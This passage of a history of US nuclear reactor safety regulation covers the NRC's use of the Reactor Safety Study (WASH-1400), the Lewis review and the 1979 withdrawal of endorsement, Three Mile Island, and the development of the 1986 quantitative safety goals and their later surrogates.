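The NRC's staff also used the study for individual safety questions. In October 1978 the NRC asked its offices to list every use of WASH-1400 in licensing. They found 177, counting some more than once. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the staff, later sent the results to the appeal board in the licensing case for the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. Usually the study had only supported a conclusion the staff had reached by other means. Harold Denton, who ran the survey, identified three cases that needed another look.

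In the first, the staff had used the study's core-melt probability to recommend a new limit for accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should, the problem over which Hanauer and General Electric had clashed in 1969. The limit was one in a million per reactor-year, or 2 percent of the study's total for core melts. Any error in the study's estimate would therefore carry over into the limit.

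The second case was about the batteries and other direct-current sources that operate a plant's controls. A consultant to the NRC's advisory committee worried that a plant might lose both of its separate supplies at once. In 1977 the staff calculated that this would melt the core less than 5 times in 10 million reactor-years. Since that was at most 1 percent of the study's total, they called the contribution negligible and concluded that plants already gave adequate protection. But the small share did not show that the total was acceptable. The survey recommended rechecking the calculation, partly to see whether it had relied on the geometric mean, as Rasmussen's team had for connected failures.

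The third case involved the planned Clinch River breeder reactor, for which the staff had used the study's estimates of how long a containment would hold after a meltdown.

Denton judged that the staff had used the study in a "cautious and prudent" way. He admitted, however, that the NRC had not properly qualified the uncertainties in most of its letters on the subject, and that one could not tell from the record how far the study had influenced the staff's views. He also cited an opposing memorandum, in which D. L. Basdekas wrote that reliance on the study had contributed to faulty decisions and faulty statements to Congress.

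Companies and state governments used the figures too. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, relied on the study's absolute accident probabilities in several technical reports submitted to the NRC. An investigation of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey projected the study's failure probabilities over 30 years. Saul Levine, who had run the Reactor Safety Study day to day, questioned the projection in a letter to the state's environmental department, noting that the study used a five-year horizon.

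### Kendall and Udall

In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* challenged the NRC's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Henry Kendall, a physicist and one of the group's founders, called the study's central findings "technically bankrupt" on *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*. He did not think Rasmussen had been dishonest, but he believed that the AEC had badly needed a report showing that reactors were safe, and that people can unintentionally arrive at the results they want.

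Kendall claimed that the uncertainties were too large to rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he added that reactors might be safe. He thought engineers could not yet calculate the risk, partly because reactors had not run for long enough, but that they might be able to later.

Udall went further and accused Rasmussen of trying to quantify things that could not be quantified. He contrasted the study with calculating the odds of being dealt a straight flush. This is a good contrast because a card player knows which 52 cards are in the deck, whereas a reactor analyst has to estimate failure rates and may not know every way a reactor can fail. But this difficulty is greatest for the estimate of overall risk, which engineers did not need in order to fix the valves at Surry.

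Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially over the executive summary, and in July 1977 the NRC set up a group to review the study.

### The Lewis review

Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group of seven. Robert Budnitz came from the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, Herbert Kouts from Brookhaven, William Rowe from the Environmental Protection Agency, Frank von Hippel from Princeton and Fredrik Zachariasen from the California Institute of Technology. Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity companies' research body. Some members had criticised the study and others had defended it. Budnitz took a senior research post at the NRC in August 1978, a month before the group finished, but Lewis told the NRC that the commissioners had never tried to influence the result.

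The group published its findings in September 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). They called WASH-1400 a conscientious and honest effort, and judged event trees and fault trees a sound method that the NRC should use more widely. They thought it wrong to call the method fundamentally flawed, because it only applies logic to a system. They objected instead to the study's data, statistics and presentation.

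The reviewers accepted the use of failure records from other industries as the best anyone could have done, although they noted that some distributions were based on only a few observations. They also accepted expert judgement as a source of probabilities, citing horse racing, where the final betting odds reflect the opinions of experienced people and closely match the results over many races. Judgement is least reliable where nobody has experience, as with the bursting of the steel vessel around the core.

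The reviewers doubted that the team was right to treat fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error as negligible. They also objected to applying two plants' results to 98 others without widening the error range. At Peach Bottom, for example, an automatic device that switched off the circulation pumps after a failed shutdown made a core melt from that cause ten times less likely. Many reactors lacked the device in 1975, and some still did in 1978.

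Some of the statistical errors mattered little. Lewis and colleagues thought that using a lognormal curve where the data did not fit one would distort a result by a factor of two or three at most. They called moving 10 percent of each release category's probability into neighbouring categories "plain wrong", even though it raised the estimated risk, and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

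### The control rods

They criticised the geometric mean most harshly. Their example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to enter the core and stop the chain reaction.

One rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If the three failures were independent, all three rods would fail together once in a trillion demands, and the team took this as its lower limit. For the upper limit, it assumed that when one rod failed, the other two would also fail 1 percent of the time, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean of the two limits is one in a billion.

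Lewis and colleagues considered the lower limit absurdly low, but it affected the answer as much as the upper limit did. Making the lower limit 100 times smaller would have reduced the team's answer tenfold, without any new evidence about control rods. An ordinary average of the two limits gives about one in 2 million, roughly 500 times the team's figure. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

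They preferred a later analysis by the NRC's staff, which was based on an observed failure, although a single failure is thin evidence. A test had found the shutdown system of a German reactor out of order. One such failure in 659 reactor-years gives a rate of about 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a broken system would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, or 4 percent of a year. The chance that the system is broken when a reactor needs it is therefore about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

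The reviewers recommended that when the data are this poor, analysts should give a range instead of a single number and carry it through every later step of the calculation. They also wanted the range to be narrow enough to be useful, and the limits for the control rods were too wide for that.

### Too high or too low

Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions and no way to weigh them against each other. The study's team had given operators little credit for improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done during the fire, and had often followed the regulators' habit of choosing pessimistic values, which raised the estimate. Its weak treatment of common-cause failures, and the possibility that it had missed some accidents, pointed to an estimate that was too low.

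They were certain, however, that the study had understated its uncertainty. They thought the team's error factor of five was too small, but had no time to work out a better one.

A larger error factor would also raise the mean, and with it the expected number of accidents. If the median is one in 20,000, the mean is about one in 12,000 with an error factor of five, and about one in 3,000 with a factor of 25, a value chosen here only for illustration. The reviewers treated the confusion between mean and median as a problem of clarity, since a reader who knows the distribution can convert one into the other. But the conversion gives the wrong result if the published error factor is wrong.

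The reviewers disagreed about how much risk the team might have missed. They agreed that no analysis of this kind can be complete, and that the important question is whether the missing accidents would at least double the total risk. Nobody had identified such an accident since 1975. Some members concluded that anything still undiscovered would at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Von Hippel doubted that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience had already proved. By then the largest reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, so their record proved little about how rare meltdowns were.

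The number of deaths in an accident was uncertain too. The team put the dose that kills half of those exposed at 510 rads, assuming that hospitals across the country would carefully treat everyone with a high radiation dose. The reviewers found this figure as reasonable as any other, but specialists' estimates ranged from about 400 to 600 rads, enough to double or halve the number of early deaths. With minimal treatment, about three times as many people would die. The reviewers thought hospitals would probably respond as the team assumed, but nobody had shown that they could, or planned for it properly.

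### Peer review and the executive summary

Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable" because readers could not follow a calculation from beginning to end. This hampered outside review, which they considered the best way to establish that a study of this size was correct. They found that the study team had evaded some sound comments on the draft and failed to acknowledge others.

The reviewers also blamed the critics. They complained that in debates about reactor safety, people called anything anyone wrote "peer comment", so serious objections got lost among the rest. Some of the NRC's staff had responded with what the reviewers called, at worst, a "siege mentality", and kept defending the control-rod calculation long after they should have stopped.

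The reviewers concluded that the executive summary described the study poorly. It did not show the full consequences of an accident, it put too little emphasis on the uncertainty, and people had misused it. The NRC's short history quotes their complaint about the summary's "soothing tones". Harold Lewis told the commissioners that it was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that the NRC should not have attached it to the study as a summary.

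The reviewers also criticised the NRC for not adequately changing its research or inspections after the study found that small pipe breaks, ordinary shutdowns and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. The NRC had promoted the study's least reliable number while neglecting these more reliable findings.

### The industry's reply

EPRI, which had already published its own critique of WASH-1400, responded to the Lewis Committee in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the contractor Science Applications. EPRI agreed with the committee on most points but disagreed about accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down, and about whether the study's numbers were too high or too low.

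According to EPRI, the study most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. For the core-melt figure of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, that means a most likely value of about one in 240,000 and a worst possible value of about one in 5,000. EPRI also concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so the industry's experts agreed with the reviewers that the study had claimed too much precision.

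EPRI had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but that does not make its calculation wrong. Its reply shows how widely competent analysts could disagree. Loewenstein, who worked for EPRI, had endorsed the finding that nobody could tell the direction of the error.

### The statement of 18 January 1979

The commissioners accepted the review's findings on 18 January 1979 and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. They agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and promised to properly review any future risk assessment at the NRC. They accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute values uncritically in regulation or public policy, and said they did not consider its estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. They also promised to correct earlier letters and statements to Congress and the public where necessary.

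The commissioners did not withdraw the study or its method. They told the staff to keep using parts of the study where the data and techniques were good enough, and they supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisions.

Instructions to the staff accompanied the statement. Anyone who asked for the study or its summary would from then on receive the Lewis review and the policy statement with it. Until the staff had written more detailed procedures, which were due by 30 June 1979, the commissioners set these rules:

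| Use | What staff could not do | What staff could do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing reactors with other hazards | Quote the study's overall results without their wide uncertainty | Make the comparison if they also noted how hard it is to trust estimates far below what experience can confirm |
| Analysing accidents and safety systems | Estimate the absolute failure probability of a system without adequate data | Rank accidents by their relative importance |
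| Making regulatory decisions | Rely mainly on the study's event probabilities | Compare alternative designs or requirements, taking the reviewers' criticisms into account |
| Judging individual sites | Base a licence on the consequence model before improving and testing it | Use the model for comparisons that were not the main basis of the review |

All four rules are less strict about relative comparisons than absolute values, because some errors cancel out in a comparison. Suppose engineers estimate that one design will melt down once in 20,000 reactor-years and another once in 80,000. Both estimates depend on the same pump failure rate. If pumps really fail ten times as often, both risk estimates may be ten times too low, but the first design is still four times as likely to melt down as the second.

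The errors do not always cancel. If the second design is safer on paper only because it has a backup pump, and the analysts overlooked a fire that would destroy both pumps, the comparison is wrong too. For this reason the commissioners allowed staff to compare only accidents or features similar enough that poor data would not invalidate the result.

A relative comparison also cannot show whether a plant meets a limit. An engineer can learn that replacing a valve reduces risk more than adding a generator does without learning whether the plant would be safe enough after both changes. To enforce a numerical limit, the NRC would have needed absolute risk estimates, which it had just told its staff not to trust without better data.

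### What people took from it

Five days after the statement, guests on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report disagreed about its meaning. Kendall said the industry's long-standing claim that reactors were proven safe had been "demolished". He wanted the NRC to review every operating reactor and shut some of them down. John Taylor, who ran the water reactor division at Westinghouse, said the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and meant to use the techniques more effectively. He pointed out that engineers had designed the plants to standards older than the Rasmussen study, and had not relaxed those standards because of its low estimates.

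Kendall and Taylor were describing different parts of the statement. Kendall was right that the NRC had given up the overall figure it had used as public evidence that reactors were safe. Taylor was right about the method but left out the withdrawn summary and the unreliable total.

Harold Lewis told the programme that nuclear power was no less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear" about its safety as they had been. He did not think his group's findings justified re-examining every reactor. Instead, he proposed an independent agency to investigate minor incidents at nuclear plants, like the one that investigates aircraft accidents, because theory alone would not reveal everything that could go wrong.

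The commissioners had formally supported wider use of risk assessment, but their warning had more effect inside the NRC. Tom Murley, who later directed reactor regulation there, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". The short history describes risk assessment as dead until the accident at Three Mile Island two months later.

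## 1979–1986: from Three Mile Island to numerical safety goals

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurised water reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The control-room instruments led the operators to believe that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment held almost all the radioactivity, and people living nearby received only small doses.

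### What the accident bore out

Ten weeks before the accident, the commissioners had told their staff not to rely on WASH-1400's figure for the overall risk. The accident began with an ordinary shutdown, turned into a small loss of cooling water, and became severe because of human error. WASH-1400 had found that all three contributed heavily to the risk, and the Lewis review had complained that the NRC did too little about them.

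At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and drained water from the reactor much as a small pipe break would. The study had estimated that small pipe breaks occur about once in 1,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by 1979, so this estimate implied about a one in three chance that at least one such break would already have happened.

In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island. Harold Lewis had wanted an independent agency to investigate minor incidents like this one.

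The accident was less favourable to the study's overall estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a core melt in the first 400 reactor-years was about 2 percent. A single accident cannot prove that the estimate was too low, but it gives reason to suspect so. On the other hand, the study had assumed that a core that began to melt would melt entirely, and only half of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The accident therefore gave engineers good reason to use event trees and fault trees to look for weaknesses, but it did not settle the argument about the overall figure.

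### Requests for a stated goal

In 1976 the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), had suggested to Congress an interim limit of one serious accident in a million reactor-years, where "serious" meant about as harmful as the crash of a medium-sized airliner. On 16 May 1979, seven weeks after Three Mile Island, the committee asked the NRC to consider setting quantitative safety goals. According to Nourbakhsh's NRC history, the members recognised how uncertain risk estimates were and accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numerical goals would still provide a yardstick for that judgement.

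President Carter appointed a commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission and the NRC's own Special Inquiry Group both recommended that the NRC explain its objectives and its philosophy of reactor safety more clearly. The NRC replied that it was ready to write an "explicit policy statement on safety philosophy and the role of safety-cost tradeoffs".

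In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a paper for the commissioners, the NRC's senior staff manager (Travers, 2001) traced the safety goals to the Kemeny Commission's recommendations. According to the NRC's *Task V.A Development of Safety Policy*, the agency added the work to its action plan after the accident and closed the item when it published the goals in August 1986. A regulator can explain its philosophy without figures, but the ACRS pressed for numbers.

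### The ACRS proposal of 1980

In June 1979 the commissioners invited the ACRS to develop its idea, and on 31 October 1980 the committee sent them a trial set of goals. For most risks it proposed two figures, an upper limit above which the NRC should not accept a plant and a lower goal for plants to aim at. Between the two, the NRC would weigh the cost of improvements.

The committee proposed limits at several stages of an accident. Its goal for large-scale fuel melting was a chance of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. It set a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. The members doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that melts were far rarer than one in 10,000, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures complicated the calculation. They therefore wanted designers to plan for a melt as well as try to prevent one.

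Other limits covered the person most exposed to a plant's risk and society as a whole. The committee stated the limits for society per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than a 1,000-megawatt plant can generate in a year. According to the committee, pollution from a coal-fired plant generating that much electricity would kill 10 to 200 people. For a nuclear plant, it proposed an upper limit of ten later cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It made the limits for early deaths five times stricter.

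The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It counted N early deaths as N^1.2, so 100 deaths count as about 250 and 1,000 deaths as about 4,000. An accident ten times as large would have to be about 16 times as rare to contribute the same weighted risk. For the same reason, Farmer had drawn his line more steeply than expected harm required.

Even a plant that met all the goals would have to make further improvements if they were cheap enough, under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The ACRS suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a cancer death and, with the extra weight, up to $5 million to avert an early death. For economic losses, it would have required owners to spend up to twice the expected saving.

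The committee's limits applied to averages over the range of possible estimates, not to medians like those in WASH-1400. The average rises with uncertainty, so the limits would be harder to meet for a plant whose risk was poorly understood.

### Rival proposals and the 1981 workshops

The Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade association, proposed its own goals. It wanted to keep the risk of death for the most exposed person below one in 100,000 a year and the frequency of serious core damage below one in 10,000 reactor-years. At that frequency, it expected accidents as serious as Three Mile Island about once every several decades.

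Chauncey Starr of EPRI would have relied heavily on owners' self-interest, arguing that protecting the investment in a plant often required more safety than protecting the public did. Three Mile Island supports his argument, because the accident destroyed an expensive reactor while harming few people, if any. Starr acknowledged that self-interested owners would not pay for features that protect only the public, such as a containment or a remote site, and wanted the NRC to set requirements for those. He proposed an upper bound on individual risk of about one death per 10,000 people per year.

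General Atomic, a reactor company, drew limit lines like Farmer's and offered two versions for society as a whole. At a frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years, its "balanced" policy would have allowed 100 later cancer deaths, and its stricter alternative 0.1. The same engineers, using the same methods, offered limits 1,000 times apart, and only a judgement about values could decide between them.

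In April 1981 the NRC brought together people from industry, universities and public interest groups in Palo Alto, California. According to the NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* (1981), the panel on numerical goals, chaired by Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis review, found the limits in the various proposals "remarkably similar". The panel was surprised because the criteria behind them were "largely arbitrary". The limits were closest for core damage, where the ACRS and the Forum both chose one in 10,000. But for individual deaths, Starr's upper bound was ten times the Forum's limit.

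Kouts's panel supported numerical goals because they would make regulation "less capricious and more objective". It wanted the NRC to test its rules against the goals but not to use them to license individual plants, because analysts could not yet calculate the risks well enough. The panel almost unanimously rejected the ALARA principle, that risks should be kept as low as reasonably achievable. It argued that a university would not survive if it withheld degrees from students who had met every requirement on the grounds that they could do better with a little more effort. The analogy is imperfect because, unlike a student who just passes, a plant that just meets its goal still imposes a risk on its neighbours, which the owner might be able to reduce cheaply.

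The panel on qualitative goals, chaired by the economist Lester Lave, was more cautious about the numbers. It described probabilities such as one in 10 million as "on the border of what is knowable", and wanted the NRC to label them as theoretical and to publish the data and models behind them. It also thought the NRC had to consider how risks and benefits were distributed, as well as deaths and illness. The panel called the ACRS proposal an exemplary beginning but said the NRC could not accept it as written.

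### The 1982 draft

After a second workshop in July 1981, the NRC published a proposed policy for comment in February 1982. The proposal kept the one in 10,000 limit on core melts but dropped the paired limits and goals and the extra weight for large accidents. It also replaced the committee's figures for deaths with a ratio. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people nearby already faced, and no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of dying from cancer.

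A ratio is easier to explain than a small probability. It also changes with its baseline, so if roads became safer, the limit on reactors would tighten.

In the draft, the NRC also proposed comparing the cost of a safety improvement with its benefit, valued at $1,000 per person-rem averted, even at plants that already met the limits. A person-rem is a radiation dose of one rem to one person, so 1,000 people who each receive one rem receive 1,000 person-rem. The rem is a unit that accounts for the biological effect of radiation. The Atomic Industrial Forum had suggested $100 per person-rem, which it considered equivalent to $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the NRC's figure was equivalent to $10 million per life saved.

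Suppose that a meltdown would expose the public to a million person-rem, and that a new valve would make meltdowns less frequent by one per 100,000 reactor-years. Over 30 years the valve would avert an expected 300 person-rem, so the guideline would justify spending up to $300,000 on it. If the estimated reduction were ten times too high, the guideline would justify only $30,000. An error of that size was quite possible, and it would determine whether the plant's owner bought the valve.

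### The trial, 1983–1985

In March 1983 the NRC issued a revised policy for a two-year evaluation. It renamed the guidelines "quantitative design objectives" and removed the ALARA requirement from the goal for society. It limited the cost-benefit figure mainly to plants that missed an objective, and told staff to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives.

The NRC's *Revised Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1983), a marked-up draft from that January, shows some of the commissioners' changes. One added sentence made the core-melt limit subordinate to the limits on deaths. A plant that exceeded the limit of one melt in 10,000 reactor-years would still do well on the main objectives if its strong containment kept the risk to its neighbours low.

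In the draft, the commissioners also answered a moral objection to writing down a limit. "We are discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths," they wrote, comparing reactors with driving, swimming and flying, all of which are bound to kill some people. The comparison is partly fair, since any regulator that allows cars accepts some deaths in advance. But unlike swimmers, many people living near a plant did not choose the risk.

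The commissioners said they did not make the numbers binding because the techniques were complex and the uncertainties large. They seriously doubted whether anyone could verify with enough confidence that a particular plant met a numerical limit. They barred the use of the goals in licensing and did not allow parties to argue about them at licensing hearings.

During the trial, NRC staff compared a few earlier decisions with what the goals would have suggested and found them generally consistent. But the result depended so much on how the staff applied the goals, treated the uncertainties, and weighed other considerations that the comparison was unlikely to show a clear conflict.

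The ACRS reviewed the results in July 1985. It agreed with a group of senior staff that risk assessment had proved very valuable for setting priorities and addressing safety problems at particular plants. This was a large change from January 1979, although the committee still wanted staff to combine the results with traditional safety reviews.

The committee also wanted the NRC to measure cancer risk among people within ten miles of a plant instead of 50. The cancer objective limits average risk, so if all the risk fell within ten miles and people lived evenly across the 50-mile circle, which has 25 times the area, averaging over 50 miles would make the risk look 25 times smaller. Harold Denton, who ran reactor regulation at the NRC, had suggested a distance of one mile.

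In early 1986 the NRC staff proposed that the policy not state the numerical health objectives separately. The ACRS objected in March that the policy should state them explicitly. It also worried that cost-benefit calculations might dominate safety decisions. On 15 April, eleven days before a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, it recommended a new limit of one in a million per reactor-year on the chance of a very large release of radioactivity.

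### The goals

The commissioners reached agreement in June 1986, just before their chairman, Nunzio Palladino, retired. His successor, Lando Zech, signed the statement, which the NRC published in August. It contains two qualitative safety goals:

- **Individuals:** The NRC should protect members of the public from the consequences of operating nuclear plants so that "individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health".
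- **Society:** The risks to life and health from operating nuclear plants should be "comparable to or less than" those of producing electricity by "viable competing technologies", and should not add significantly to the other risks society faces.

Two quantitative health objectives serve to measure whether plants achieve these goals:

- **Prompt deaths:** For an average individual in the vicinity of a plant, the risk of a prompt fatality from reactor accidents should be no higher than 0.1 percent of the total prompt fatality risk from the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
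- **Cancer deaths:** For the population in the area near a plant, the risk of dying of cancer because of its operation should be no higher than 0.1 percent of the total cancer fatality risk from all other causes.

For prompt deaths, the vicinity extends one mile from the site boundary. If nobody lives there, analysts assume that one person lives a mile away. The 1983 draft defined the average individual's risk as the sum of the risks to everyone living within a mile, divided by the number of residents. For cancer, the commissioners accepted the ten-mile distance because they reasoned that most of the significant exposure would fall within it.

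The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), a column of short news items, reported the commissioners' approval on 20 June. It mentioned the 0.1 percent limit on cancer deaths but not the limit on prompt deaths.

### What the percentages amount to

In the 1980s about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The limits follow directly:

| Objective | Existing yearly risk | 0.1 percent of it |
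|---|---|---|
| Prompt death | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Cancer death | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1 million |

If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant at the limit, accidents there would promptly kill one of them every 2,000 years on average. If 100,000 people live within ten miles, the plant would cause one cancer death among them every five years, and other causes of cancer would kill about 1,000 of them in the same five years.

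The limit for prompt deaths is 2,500 times the NRC's 1975 published figure for a person's yearly risk of being killed by a reactor accident, which was one in 5 billion. But the 1975 figure was an estimate averaged over 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor. The 1986 figure is a limit for people living within one mile, who face a much higher risk than the average person within 25 miles.

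The study had estimated about 0.003 early deaths a year from 100 reactors, or 3 in 100,000 per reactor. If all of that risk fell on 1,000 people within a mile of each plant, each person's risk would be 3 in 100 million a year. The limit is about 17 times higher. Much of the gap between the 1975 and 1986 figures therefore comes from whom the analysts counted. The rest is the NRC's allowance for reactors being more dangerous than the study had estimated, which was prudent after the NRC had disowned the estimate.

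The industry argued for a ratio of 1 percent, which would have raised the limits to 5 in a million for prompt deaths and 2 in 100,000 for cancer. The commissioners' wording gave this argument some support, since they wrote that 0.1 percent was low enough that people near a plant should have no special concern, but that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant. The stricter ratio does leave room for error. If a plant's estimated risk is at the 0.1 percent limit and the estimate is ten times too low, the true risk is 1 percent of the existing risk, which equals the limit the industry proposed.

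### Uncertainty and sabotage

The commissioners told staff to compare mean estimates with the objectives. Suppose analysts put a plant's median risk of prompt death at 2 in 10 million a year. If the error factor is 3, the mean is about 2.5 in 10 million and the plant meets the objective. If the error factor is 10, the mean is about 5.3 in 10 million and the plant fails. Using the mean therefore gives owners a reason to reduce uncertainty as well as risk.

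But the mean includes only the uncertainty that analysts have put into the calculation, so it leaves out accidents that nobody has thought of. The commissioners wrote that using means did not remove the need to quantify and understand the main uncertainties, such as how a melting core behaves, how radioactive material escapes and whether the containment holds. Experience of severe accidents was too limited to settle these questions, so the commissioners wanted staff to balance the probabilities with deterministic arguments.

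They also refused to let the goals replace the NRC's regulations. A plant that met both health objectives still had to follow every rule, and the goals could not be the only basis for a licensing decision. Staff could use a risk estimate as one factor in such a decision and to judge whether the rules were adequate.

The goals did not cover sabotage or the theft of nuclear material, because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring those risks. They added that the NRC would do everything necessary to keep them very low. It is hard to see how the NRC could know that a risk was very low without a way to measure it. Still, openly leaving out sabotage was better than inventing a figure for it, provided that people who quoted the total remembered the omission. The goals also excluded the fuel cycle, because the NRC had assessed its risks separately and found them small.

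### What the commissioners dropped

The table shows how the main figures changed between 1980 and 1986.

| | ACRS proposal, 1980 | Draft, 1982 | Trial version, 1983 | Final statement, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts per reactor-year | Goal of 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10,000, but subordinate to limits on deaths | No figure |
| Extra weight for large accidents | Yes | No | No | No |
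| Value of averting harm | $1 million per cancer death, $5 million per early death | $1,000 per person-rem | $1,000 per person-rem, mainly for plants that miss an objective | No figure |
| Distance for cancer risk | Most exposed individuals | 50 miles | 50 miles | 10 miles |
| Large releases | Limit on the chance of one after a melt | No figure | No figure | Below 1 in a million per reactor-year, for staff to examine |

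In 1986 the commissioners replaced the core-melt limit with a promise of a programme to provide "reasonable assurance" that no American plant would have an accident that severely damaged its core. The promise sounds stronger than the 1983 limit of one melt in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one melt in 30 years. The 1986 wording gives no probability from which readers could calculate such a chance and judge whether it was acceptable.

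The proposed limit on large releases was one in a million, the same figure AEC advisers had wanted in 1950. The commissioners put it forward only for staff to study, and they did not define a large release.

Commissioner James Asselstine approved the statement but published additional views. He wanted it to limit containment failure to fewer than one in 100 severe core damage accidents. Other commissioners and the industry had argued that nobody understood meltdowns well enough to set such a limit. Asselstine replied that analysts needed the same knowledge to calculate whether a plant met the health objectives, so the NRC could not consistently accept one calculation and reject the other. His argument is strong because both calculations depend on how likely the containment is to hold.

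Asselstine would also have defined a large release as one that gives a person at the site boundary a whole-body dose of 5 rem, the level that federal emergency guidance aimed to keep the public below. The NRC's rules already required it to weigh costs against benefits, and he wanted it to settle how to do so. He thought that the commissioners had considered what existing plants could already achieve when they set the goals, and that the next generation of reactors should have to be substantially safer.

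Commissioner Frederick Bernthal wrote that he did not disapprove of the statement but thought it left too much unsaid. He proposed limiting severe core damage in the United States to once in 100 years on average, and accidents with substantial damage outside the plant to once in 1,000 years. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, the core-damage limit equals the one in 10,000 per reactor-year that the commissioners had just removed. Bernthal also wanted 90 percent confidence that a plant met its limit on harm to the public, a stricter test than comparing the mean with the limit.

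His other objection was that the health objectives limit each person's risk regardless of how many people share it. The Zion plant, near Chicago, and the Palo Verde plant, in the Arizona desert, had to meet the same limits, although an accident at Zion could harm far more people. Bernthal pointed out that a reactor in New York's Central Park could satisfy the objectives. The ACRS proposal would have accounted for this difference by limiting total deaths and giving extra weight to large accidents. In the final statement, only the qualitative goal for society addresses total deaths, and it sets no numerical limit.

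## 1986–2026: what the numerical goals did in practice

The health objectives limit a neighbour's average chance of dying, which nobody can measure at a plant. Analysts have to estimate it from how often the core is damaged, how often the containment then fails, how much radioactivity escapes and who is downwind. An engineer deciding whether to replace a pump needs a limit on a much earlier step in that calculation. The NRC's staff and the ACRS spent the next decade looking for one.

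### The 1990 decision

The staff proposed a plan in January 1987, and the ACRS rejected it. According to Nourbakhsh's NRC history, the committee wanted a hierarchy instead, with the two qualitative goals first, then the health objectives, then the limit of one large release in a million reactor-years. Below these it put two objectives for the plant itself: less than one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, and less than one chance in ten that a melt would lead to a large release.

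The levels were not quite compatible, because a plant that just met both plant objectives would have a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the level above allowed. The committee also warned of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but thought the NRC would still make more consistent decisions with the numbers than without them.

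In June 1990, the commissioners called one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years a very useful benchmark for judging the rules on accident prevention. But they thought the uncertainties in risk assessment were still too large for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards or requirements. Staff could use the goals to judge the regulations in general, while the NRC would continue to decide case by case whether a plant gave adequate protection.

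An owner whose plant missed the goals could therefore keep its licence by following the rules, unless the NRC found a particular hazard that the rules did not cover. Yet Callan, then the NRC's senior staff manager, wrote in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1998) that in the same 1990 decision the NRC had told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The published policy statement does not mention this instruction.

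### The large release that nobody could define

The commissioners had left the term "large release" undefined in 1986. In 1989 the staff suggested that it cover any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The commissioners wanted a definition that depended on the plant but not on its site. The staff then proposed defining it as an amount of radioactivity, still to be calculated, that could promptly kill at least one person at a representative site.

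In May 1993 the NRC staff gave up trying to define a large release. They had found that any definition, combined with a frequency of one in a million reactor-years, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and the smallest release that counts as large would kill one of them. If that release happens once in a million reactor-years, the average resident's yearly risk is one in a billion, 500 times lower than the limit of 5 in 10 million.

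The commissioners ended the work in June 1993. The abandoned guideline is still in the policy statement because in 2001 they declined to issue a revised version without it. They wanted to wait for a more thorough revision, which they have not made.

### The two surrogates

In 1995 EPRI introduced a narrower idea, the large early release. The NRC's staff defined it as a significant, unmitigated release from the containment before people nearby can effectively evacuate. Timing matters because people who evacuate in time do not receive a fatal dose.

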